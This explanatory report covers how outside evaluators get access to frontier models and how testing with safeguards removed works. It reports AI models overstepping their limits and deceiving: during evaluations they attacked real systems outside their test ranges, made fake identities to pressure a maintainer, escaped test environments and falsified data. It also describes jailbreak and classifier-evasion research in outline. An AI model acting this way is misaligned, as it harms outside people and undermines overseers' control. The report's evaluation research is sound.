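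OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT‑5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT‑5 as examples of work that it reviewed and then allowed to be published. METR has said the most about what the review involved. Its GPT‑5 report, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR added that no other report then on its website had needed such approval. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone.

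A second review concerned OpenAI's open model gpt‑oss‑120b. Before releasing it, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for misuse to see how dangerous it could become, and asked METR to critique the method. METR (2025) recommended, among other things, that OpenAI set out clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable in a dangerous field. METR's account of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it treats drafts as confidential, and METR did. METR still reported that OpenAI had not published its criteria, and marked the recommendation as only partially addressed.

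For GPT‑5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and what METR calls a "railfree" version. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI and METR informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about safety alone. METR changed no conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public. That is close to the published exceptions and more generous than the publication clause, so METR may have signed terms similar to those exceptions.

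METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI has used the review roughly as it promised, because METR knows what its drafts contained. But it comes from only one evaluator, a well-known one that OpenAI might find harder to refuse than a little-known university group. Readers also can't tell from the approved reports how often OpenAI refuses, because a blocked report would not be published and the refusal itself might stay secret.

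Other developers have had similar control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which companies shared non-public information about their risks. Each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact information, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

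### What evaluators are paid

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, credits for using its models, or both. Some assessors decline it on principle. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator still has an interest in getting the next contract, or in keeping access that may be worth more to it than the fee. An evaluator that declines payment still has an interest in keeping its access. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that began a pilot at OpenAI in December 2026, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

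Commercial ties can also go beyond fees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, reportedly declined. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings.

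### The embedded assessments of November 2026

Transluce's pilot is a newer kind of arrangement, in which outside staff work in the developer's offices. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent assessors "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also published principles for the assessors' work that month, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

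These projects are mainly about alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and about whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model that did not. Transluce's published terms do not mention helpful-only models, but they include unreleased models, which raises the same question of what an outsider may publish about a version the public cannot use.

Transluce has six weeks of access to a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of which the company uses only internally. It is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce otherwise controls the text. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions.

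Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

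Both organisations can publicly describe the conditions they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Under the 2025 confidentiality clause, an evaluator would have needed permission to disclose this information. This is a considerable improvement because readers who know what an evaluator could not see can judge how far to discount its conclusions.

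Most critics have focused on the access itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI approves the individual members of some teams and chooses which employees they may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

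### What researchers can apply for

Academics seldom receive a contract of this kind and usually apply to a programme with standard terms. OpenAI ran a round of early access for safety researchers under its *Early Access Terms* (2024). Anthropic has a standing scheme, which it explains in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Biologists at certain institutions can use OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, made an individual arrangement with Anthropic in 2024. The table compares the published terms.

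| Arrangement | Who qualifies | Safeguards removed | Monitoring | Publication | Withdrawal of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI early access, December 2024 | Safety researchers who applied by 10 January 2025 | None mentioned | OpenAI may review prompts and answers | No special rule | OpenAI may stop access without notice |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | None | Standard enforcement | No special rule | Anthropic acts when violations reach its usual thresholds |
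| OpenAI life science programme | Selected institutions with service agreements | Some limits on dual-use answers; weaponisation still blocked | Close monitoring for abuse | No special rule | No specific grounds; the Usage Policies apply |
| Greenblatt at Anthropic, 2024 | One researcher, hired as a contractor | Not public | Not public | Written authorisation to disclose confidential information | Not public |

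OpenAI's early access programme offered researchers new models sooner, including o3‑mini, but did not promise versions with fewer safeguards. This fitted poorly with its purpose, because the call for applicants, *Early access for safety testing*, invited "controlled demonstrations" of how the models could cause serious harm without further protections. The programme had no stated way for researchers to have a refusal lifted. The terms also prohibited training any model on the outputs, which ruled out testing whether a smaller model could acquire dangerous skills by imitating a larger one. Researchers did not have to report back to OpenAI, but the company could use any feedback without restriction.

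Anthropic's programme subsidises access to its standard models, which anyone can buy without applying. Successful applicants normally receive $1,000 in credits. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, sometimes receives thousands in a week and can reject them without explanation. Participants have no exemption from its usage policy, even if they are deliberately trying to break the safeguards, so successful jailbreaks could trigger enforcement. Safe-harbour proposals would protect good-faith researchers from such penalties.

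Anthropic suggests two ways round its policy. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find weaknesses. Someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an internal exemption, after which Anthropic labels the account. The second route favours people with connections, and even to them Anthropic offers only an exemption from the policy, not a model without its trained refusals. It reserves non-public models for "a very limited number" of partnerships for testing before release.

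OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* describes a similar standing scheme, in which researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in credits for publicly available models. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to safety researchers, but a researcher who believes OpenAI suspended their account by mistake can appeal.

The life science programme does relax some safeguards. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which can serve both medicine and weapons. OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security and intended use before admitting them. Applicants go through their account representative, so in practice they must already be customers. The programme suits a laboratory whose ordinary questions about viruses are often refused. It is of little use for measuring the worst the model could do, because OpenAI still blocks answers about weaponisation.

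OpenAI has an invitation-only tier that offers more permissive models for defensive computer security work, subject to its usage policies. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the company planned to extend this approach with GPT‑5.6 by reserving the riskiest cyber, biological and chemical capabilities for vetted organisations, which would receive versions with fewer safeguards.

### Greenblatt's arrangement with Anthropic

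Greenblatt had been studying at Redwood Research whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme, which roughly means hiding its real aims from its developer to pursue them later. Most of the work was done when Anthropic took him on as a contractor with what he called employee-level access to its models. This let him redo some experiments in simpler ways and try new ones, with help from Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team. He and his collaborators later released the project.

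Anthropic allowed Greenblatt to publish the confidentiality clause from his contract, which is about as broad as OpenAI's. It covered any non-public information he obtained or created through the work, including his own results, and lasted until the information became widely known, with no two-year limit. Unlike OpenAI's excerpts, it included a notice that American trade-secret law protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to an official or a lawyer. Greenblatt said he had no obligation to avoid disparaging the company, but Anthropic's communications staff reviewed his announcement of the arrangement before he posted it.

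He would have preferred to work unpaid. Anthropic would not reduce his pay to a token sum, but he asked for as little as possible and received less than he otherwise would have, with no equity.

Greenblatt recommended the arrangement to other developers. He argued that outsiders with this access could do research that needs a company's internal models while avoiding some of an employee's conflicts of interest, and that the company would have less control over how the public understood the work. A critic replied that most of the conflict would remain, because anyone who has such access, or hopes to get it, has a reason to criticise the company less. Greenblatt agreed that this was a real concern but said it applies to all research that depends on a developer's models. He thought that having neither a job nor shares at the company still made a substantial difference. They did not resolve the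 question, which one of them attributed mostly to intuition.

It is also unclear what access Greenblatt received. The Future of Life Institute, in its 2025 comparison of how companies support outside research, credited Anthropic with giving him "employee-level access". Another commentator described it as "uncensored". Greenblatt himself said he had access to models, but did not say whether they included a helpful-only version. An employee can use an unreleased model that is still trained to refuse some requests. He also did not claim to have the access to code, internal messages and colleagues that critics wanted for OpenAI's assessors in 2026. His case is a precedent for letting an outsider use a company's internal models, but it is doubtful as a precedent for removing safeguards. Other researchers could not apply for the same terms.

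### Programmes opened in 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer had publicly opened a programme through which vetted academics could apply for helpful-only models. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, provides a stipend, computing support, a mentor and API credits for about five months, but fellows "will not have internal system access". They must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. According to *Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines offers successful applicants up to six months of model access and support, but the company's application guide does not mention removing safeguards.

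By the middle of the year, researchers were asking for more, and the essay *Model access for third-parties* argued that outside safety researchers should have access to the same models as developers' own staff. Its author did not expect safeguards to be a major obstacle and had not seen researchers complain about them, but several then did. One reported that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems. Another, who worked on strategy, said that Fable often blocked requests that only involved reviewing documents and thinking through ideas.

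Participants in the same discussion said that OpenAI had once shared GPT‑4's base model (the model before it was trained to be an assistant) fairly freely with outsiders, but that developers did not share helpful-only models that way. One participant knew of programmes for security work but of none that relaxed the restrictions on using models for AI research and development. Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without those restrictions.

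A METR employee wrote that being limited to Fable with its safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well the model could do AI research. The employee would not say whether METR was limited in this way, because METR had said nothing publicly about its access beyond its published evaluations. Some participants defended this discretion, saying publicity could attract hackers or lead other organisations to pester developers for the same access. Others thought it would clearly be harmful if evaluators could not complain publicly about restrictions on a model already on sale.

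## Published reports of tests on models with safeguards removed

The fullest public accounts of these tests come from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the British and American institutes had attacked their safeguards over the previous months. Since then, UK AISI has published more itself, and developers' system cards have described more outside testing. The later accounts contain more numbers but often leave out which safeguards were off and how many days the testers had.

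### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its team of specialists in biosecurity and in breaking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that the work covered the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf and was released in July, and GPT‑5, which was released in August.

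The testers had helpful-only models and relaxed enforcement, and they could also read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, which probably saved them a lot of guesswork. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a harmful answer got through, but a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning may also learn why the monitor allowed it, and can use that to plan the next attempt.

In repeated rounds, UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built custom configurations to follow up on particular results. In response to more than a dozen reports from UK AISI, OpenAI changed the products' engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies and gave some classifiers extra training. It also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitors were improving.

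According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the full moderation system became substantially stronger over these months. That is plausible, but OpenAI gives no before-and-after figure, such as the hours a skilled tester needed to break the system in May and in August. UK AISI gives no verdict on the safeguards in its own note. OpenAI was also running three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours, which may have contributed to the improvement.

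In December 2025, UK AISI published a report on two years of its testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time UK AISI's team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The team could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. The increase fits OpenAI's account, but developers had many reasons to improve their safeguards in those years, so it is unclear how much of it came from UK AISI's access.

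### Anthropic's classifiers

The work with Anthropic focused more narrowly on the company's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. CAISI and UK AISI tested several successive versions of them, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Besides the unprotected and protected models and the classifier scores, Anthropic gave the testers internal reports and documents on the safeguards' design and the vulnerabilities it already knew about. It also gave them its detailed content policy, including specific requests that the filters should block. The policy matters because a tester without it can spend days extracting an answer that Anthropic never intended to block.

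Most of the kinds of fault Anthropic lists involved disguising harmful material so that a classifier failed to recognise it. In one case, false information in a prompt could get a request past the classifier altogether. Anthropic patched some of these faults one at a time. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that Anthropic thought a single patch would not fix, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that gradually improved a weak attack until it became an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still working on its response to this software when it published.

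The collaboration began as a series of consultations and grew over about a year. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic concludes that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries, and that repeated testing reveals complex faults that a single evaluation would miss.

The restructuring is perhaps the most substantial change either company describes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's research, but leaves the details to the companies. Anthropic does not say which institute found each fault, or whether that institute was using a model without safeguards at the time.

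### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested whether attackers could take over somebody else's ChatGPT Agent, whereas UK AISI had been studying users who want help with a weapon. OpenAI does not mention removing any safeguards for CAISI's test. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, using the agent to help find them. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination succeeded about half the time. OpenAI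 fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

Testers can find serious faults without a helpful-only model. CAISI's evidence is stronger in one respect than evidence from a version with safeguards removed, because an attack that works on the released product shows directly that customers were at risk. When an attack works on a prototype with bans and filters turned off, someone still has to determine whether those safeguards would have stopped it.

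CAISI's method would not show how much a model knows about growing a dangerous virus, which is what helpful-only models are used to test. CAISI also had more to work with than the public did, because it had already studied the system before the release.

### OpenAI's expert panel and its exchange with Anthropic

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists use a helpful-only model. The specialists were judging how useful the model was, not trying to break its defences. They worked through their own biological scenarios from beginning to end and then answered a structured survey. They scored how much the model was likely to help experts and novices, and noted where it gave detailed practical steps and where it gave only summaries. OpenAI used the results when assessing whether to release the two products, and reported the exercise in their system cards.

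OpenAI's post on external testing does not give the number of experts, the hours they spent or the scores. Experts may also find it hard to estimate how a novice would fare with the same model, because they know which follow-up questions to ask and can recognise wrong answers. Laboratory studies with novices would be better evidence. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which rates that model as highly capable in biology as a precaution and notes that laboratory studies might eventually change the rating.

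In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models, using their own internal alignment tests. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models to keep them from interrupting the tests. The models kept their trained refusals, so the testers had a more limited form of safeguard-removed access than the panel. Anthropic tested GPT‑4o, GPT‑4.1, o3 and o4‑mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results in August. Anthropic found that GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were uncertain.

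A competitor has less reason than a paid evaluator to be lenient. But each company knew that the other would also be publishing about its models, so both may have held back somewhat.

### UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The institutes' own reports focus on what a model can do. An early example is the joint American and British evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the testers had "a limited period" with the model and does not mention safeguards. Their version had trouble using software tools, so they adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. They cautioned that a better-optimised version might have scored higher on many of the tests. UK AISI kept its biological findings private.

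In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but not released to the public. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

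UK AISI then tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The first, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

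The ranges in UK AISI's tests had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the results as six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones and three in ten on Cooling Tower. By mid-May, the April report was therefore out of date as a guide to what Mythos Preview could not do. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that UK AISI estimated in February that models'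 cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 had since substantially exceeded that pace.

The April report does not specify which safeguards were off, how long the institute had the model or whether Anthropic changed anything as a result. UK AISI later said that switching off developers' cyber classifiers is standard in its cyber testing, so it probably switched them off here too. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement.

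### The incidents of July 2026

UK AISI published its *Incident Report* in August 2026 after an evaluation of models with safeguards removed went wrong. The institute had run a cyber range 122 times with seven models. It had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, and had left internet access open so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would.

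In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people and organisations outside the range. UK AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT‑5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. A maintainer spotted the code and refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. After its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, UK AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

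The institute thinks several conditions contributed. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that it could not succeed within the permitted network. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some models behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the models how they could use the internet, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. The institute's general security monitoring was not designed to watch an evaluation as it ran.

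It is unclear how much the missing classifiers mattered. With them on, the models probably could not have done much of the hacking exercise, so they might never have begun the outside attacks. But the classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and no one had asked for these attacks. UK AISI did not report running the same exercise with the classifiers on.

In this case, UK AISI, the tester, had more to change than the developers did. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment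 and monitoring.

Other testers had similar incidents. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error let them connect. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which its models had reached the internet from other organisations' test environments and entered real systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an external partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity.

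### Who received which version of GPT‑6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its system card is among the more informative about outside testers. The clearest case of access with safeguards removed is SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two protected configurations. OpenAI's production classifiers were off for the capability tests.

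Astra's helpful-only checkpoint reproduced biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. It also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts had doubts about how efficient and reliable that answer would be in practice. Astra did about as well as Sol on a set of questions about human pathogens, but for that test SecureBio used the ordinary checkpoint and excluded refused questions.

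SecureBio also tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. One organisation could therefore examine both the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, as UK AISI had asked developers to allow. OpenAI does not report changing anything in response to SecureBio's results.

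Four private red-teaming companies, by contrast, attacked Astra with its safeguards on, through a connection that showed them which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt. OpenAI calls this grey-box access. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI set the criteria itself and does not say how many hours the companies spent.

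Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills in an environment without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. In its account of the test, OpenAI does not specify whether the version Irregular tested had its safeguards.

UK AISI tested Astra in a simulation of the kind of incident that had occurred in July, with another model generating every website and tool response. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and UK AISI did not yet know how much this had affected the results.

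### How long testers had

This table gives the recorded lengths of access. "Not stated" means that the account used here for that test omits the detail.

| Test | Version supplied | Length of access |
|---|---|---|
| o1, US and UK institutes, 2024 | Pre-release version; safeguards not stated | "A limited period" |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside evaluators, 2025 | Not stated | One week |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, UK AISI, 2025 | Helpful-only models and systems with selected protections off | May to August, then continuing |
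| Anthropic's classifiers, CAISI and UK AISI, 2025 | From unprotected to fully protected | Repeated access over about a year |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and UK AISI, 2025 | Not stated | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT‑6 Astra, SecureBio, 2026 | Helpful-only, ordinary and protected versions | Not stated |
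| GPT‑6 Astra, Apollo Research, 2026 | Near-final version | Three days |
| GPT‑6 Astra, UK AISI, 2026 | Safeguards not stated | "Limited" |

The long arrangements were all attempts to improve safeguards, and the recorded short ones were evaluations of a model about to be released. This makes commercial sense because testing filters does not delay a launch, since the developer can keep repairing them afterward, while an evaluation meant to inform a release has to fit between the model's completion and its launch, and every additional day may delay the product. Charnock and colleagues also point out that, during a long evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the testers' version no longer represents it.

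These figures don't show that evaluators got more time between 2025 and 2026. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and could see the model's reasoning while running tests at high volume on only two of them. That is no more time than it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and far less than the 20 business days in the European code.

The short testing periods limited what the testers could conclude. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Given how often this happened and how little time it had for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. UK AISI ran out of time for its planned tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring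 while working as an agent.

Testers can also run out of time after they have found a fault. OpenAI changed the cyber safeguards of GPT‑5.5 in April 2026 to deal with a problem, and says its own external red-teaming confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. UK AISI could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In May, the head of the institute's red team described getting hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, presumably the same model, after about six hours.

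### Unpublished tests and missing comparisons

The companies chose which collaborations to write about, and in both accounts from September 2025, outsiders found faults and the developer fixed them. A developer would have had little reason to publish a post about a fault it refused to fix, or about months of access that turned up nothing useful, so the published accounts may well be more favorable than the full record.

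The total number of tests is not public. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only a few have been described publicly in detail. According to The Star, UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The Indian Express observed that the British government's announcement in October did not list all the models being tested. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often testers receive a helpful-only model, or how often they find something serious when they do.

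Not all of the omissions favour the developers. Governments have the strongest reasons to withhold the most alarming results, particularly those about biological weapons, so the published cases may also understate what testers have found.

Even a complete list would not show how much the special access contributed. In the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, testers received unprotected models along with internal documents, information from the monitors or classifiers, and regular conversations with the engineers. Any of these might have led them to a particular fault. OpenAI says that some of the failures would have been much harder for outsiders to find. This is probably right, but outsiders might still have found them, and the company does not give a number.

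None of these accounts includes a fair comparison of testing with and without a helpful-only model. Such a trial would give two similar teams the same protected system for the same number of weeks, and give only one of them the helpful-only model as well. The developer could then compare the faults each team found. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent cannot serve as the comparison, because a different team was looking for a different kind of flaw.

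## Experiments on what removing safeguards changes in the results

In an invented example, a model can solve 60 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test but refuses 70 of them at random, regardless of difficulty. It attempts the other 30 and solves 60% of them, or 18 tasks, so it scores 18%. A weaker model that never refuses but can solve only 18 tasks gets the same score. Nobody can tell the two models apart by score alone, but anyone who got past the first model's refusals could use it to solve more than three times as many tasks as the second.

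### Separating refusal from inability

A model's score is its ability multiplied by the share of tasks it attempts. A strong model that solves 60% of the tasks it attempts, but attempts only 30% of them, scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A weak model that attempts every task and solves 18% gets the same score, 0.18 × 1 = 0.18. The tester can't work out both ability and the share attempted from the score alone, and so needs another measurement.

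One option is to give the same 100 tasks to a helpful-only version of each model. If the training that removed the refusals did not change the models' abilities, the strong model's score rises to about 60% and the weak model's stays at 18%.

The easier option is to test the production model and record its refusals. If the model refuses 70 of 100 tasks and solves 18 of the other 30, the tester estimates its ability at 60%. This estimate assumes the refusals are random, but real models refuse tasks that look dangerous, which may also be the hardest. Without that assumption, the model might be able to solve anywhere from 18 to 88 of the 100 tasks, depending on how many of the refused ones it could do. Even if the refusals are random, they shrink the sample. With 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 42% to 78%, compared with 50% to 70% for 100 attempts.

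Testers also have to notice refusals, because a success rate alone would count them as ordinary failures. *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking exercises for language models, lists them task by task. Only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined any tasks on ethical grounds. In one exercise, Claude 3 Opus stopped just before writing the exploit, so it had evidently made some progress on the task.

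Some researchers score refusals as failures. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested four models without human help on a long virology exercise and gave each refusal a zero. They acknowledge that refusals limit what can be concluded from the results on this exercise. A zero is the right score for measuring how much the public product helps, but it understates the model's knowledge.

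A model can also hold back without refusing, by giving a vague or wrong answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish this from a real limit on its ability. They add that evaluators need to see the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, because it may cause the model to hold back. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpful answers.

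Counting refusals could become less useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter a malicious user better than refusals, because the user does not realise that a safeguard has intervened. If developers adopted this idea, evaluators would not realise it either. They would need a version without that safeguard, or access to the model's reasoning, to tell whether an error came from the safeguard or from a lack of knowledge.

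### Comparisons with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards, because policymakers can learn more from the two together than from either alone. It argues that the results without safeguards estimate the harm an attacker could do with unrestricted access. If a model scores low both ways, it probably lacks the dangerous ability being tested. If it scores high only without safeguards, its safety depends on how well they resist attack. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which makes the same case, most AI companies report only one kind of result.

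Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come close to a proper comparison of results with and without safeguards, but Fable 5's cybersecurity score mostly measured the older model used in its place. SecureBio had both helpful-only and protected versions of GPT‑6 Astra, but according to OpenAI, it used them mainly for different tests, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the safeguards.

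Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, several with the usual safety training, and the final release candidate. But for a long exercise on acquiring and making a virus, its system card gives one main score per model: 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.845 for Opus 4.5 and 0.79 for Opus 4.6. These scores alone don't show whether Opus 4.6 was worse at the work, declined more of it or scored lower by chance. Separate scores for the helpful-only and ordinary versions would help distinguish these explanations.

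### Trials with novices

Researchers run uplift trials to measure what a person could do with a model's help, which the model's own test score does not show. These trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were off, but the models presumably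 kept their training to refuse harmful requests.

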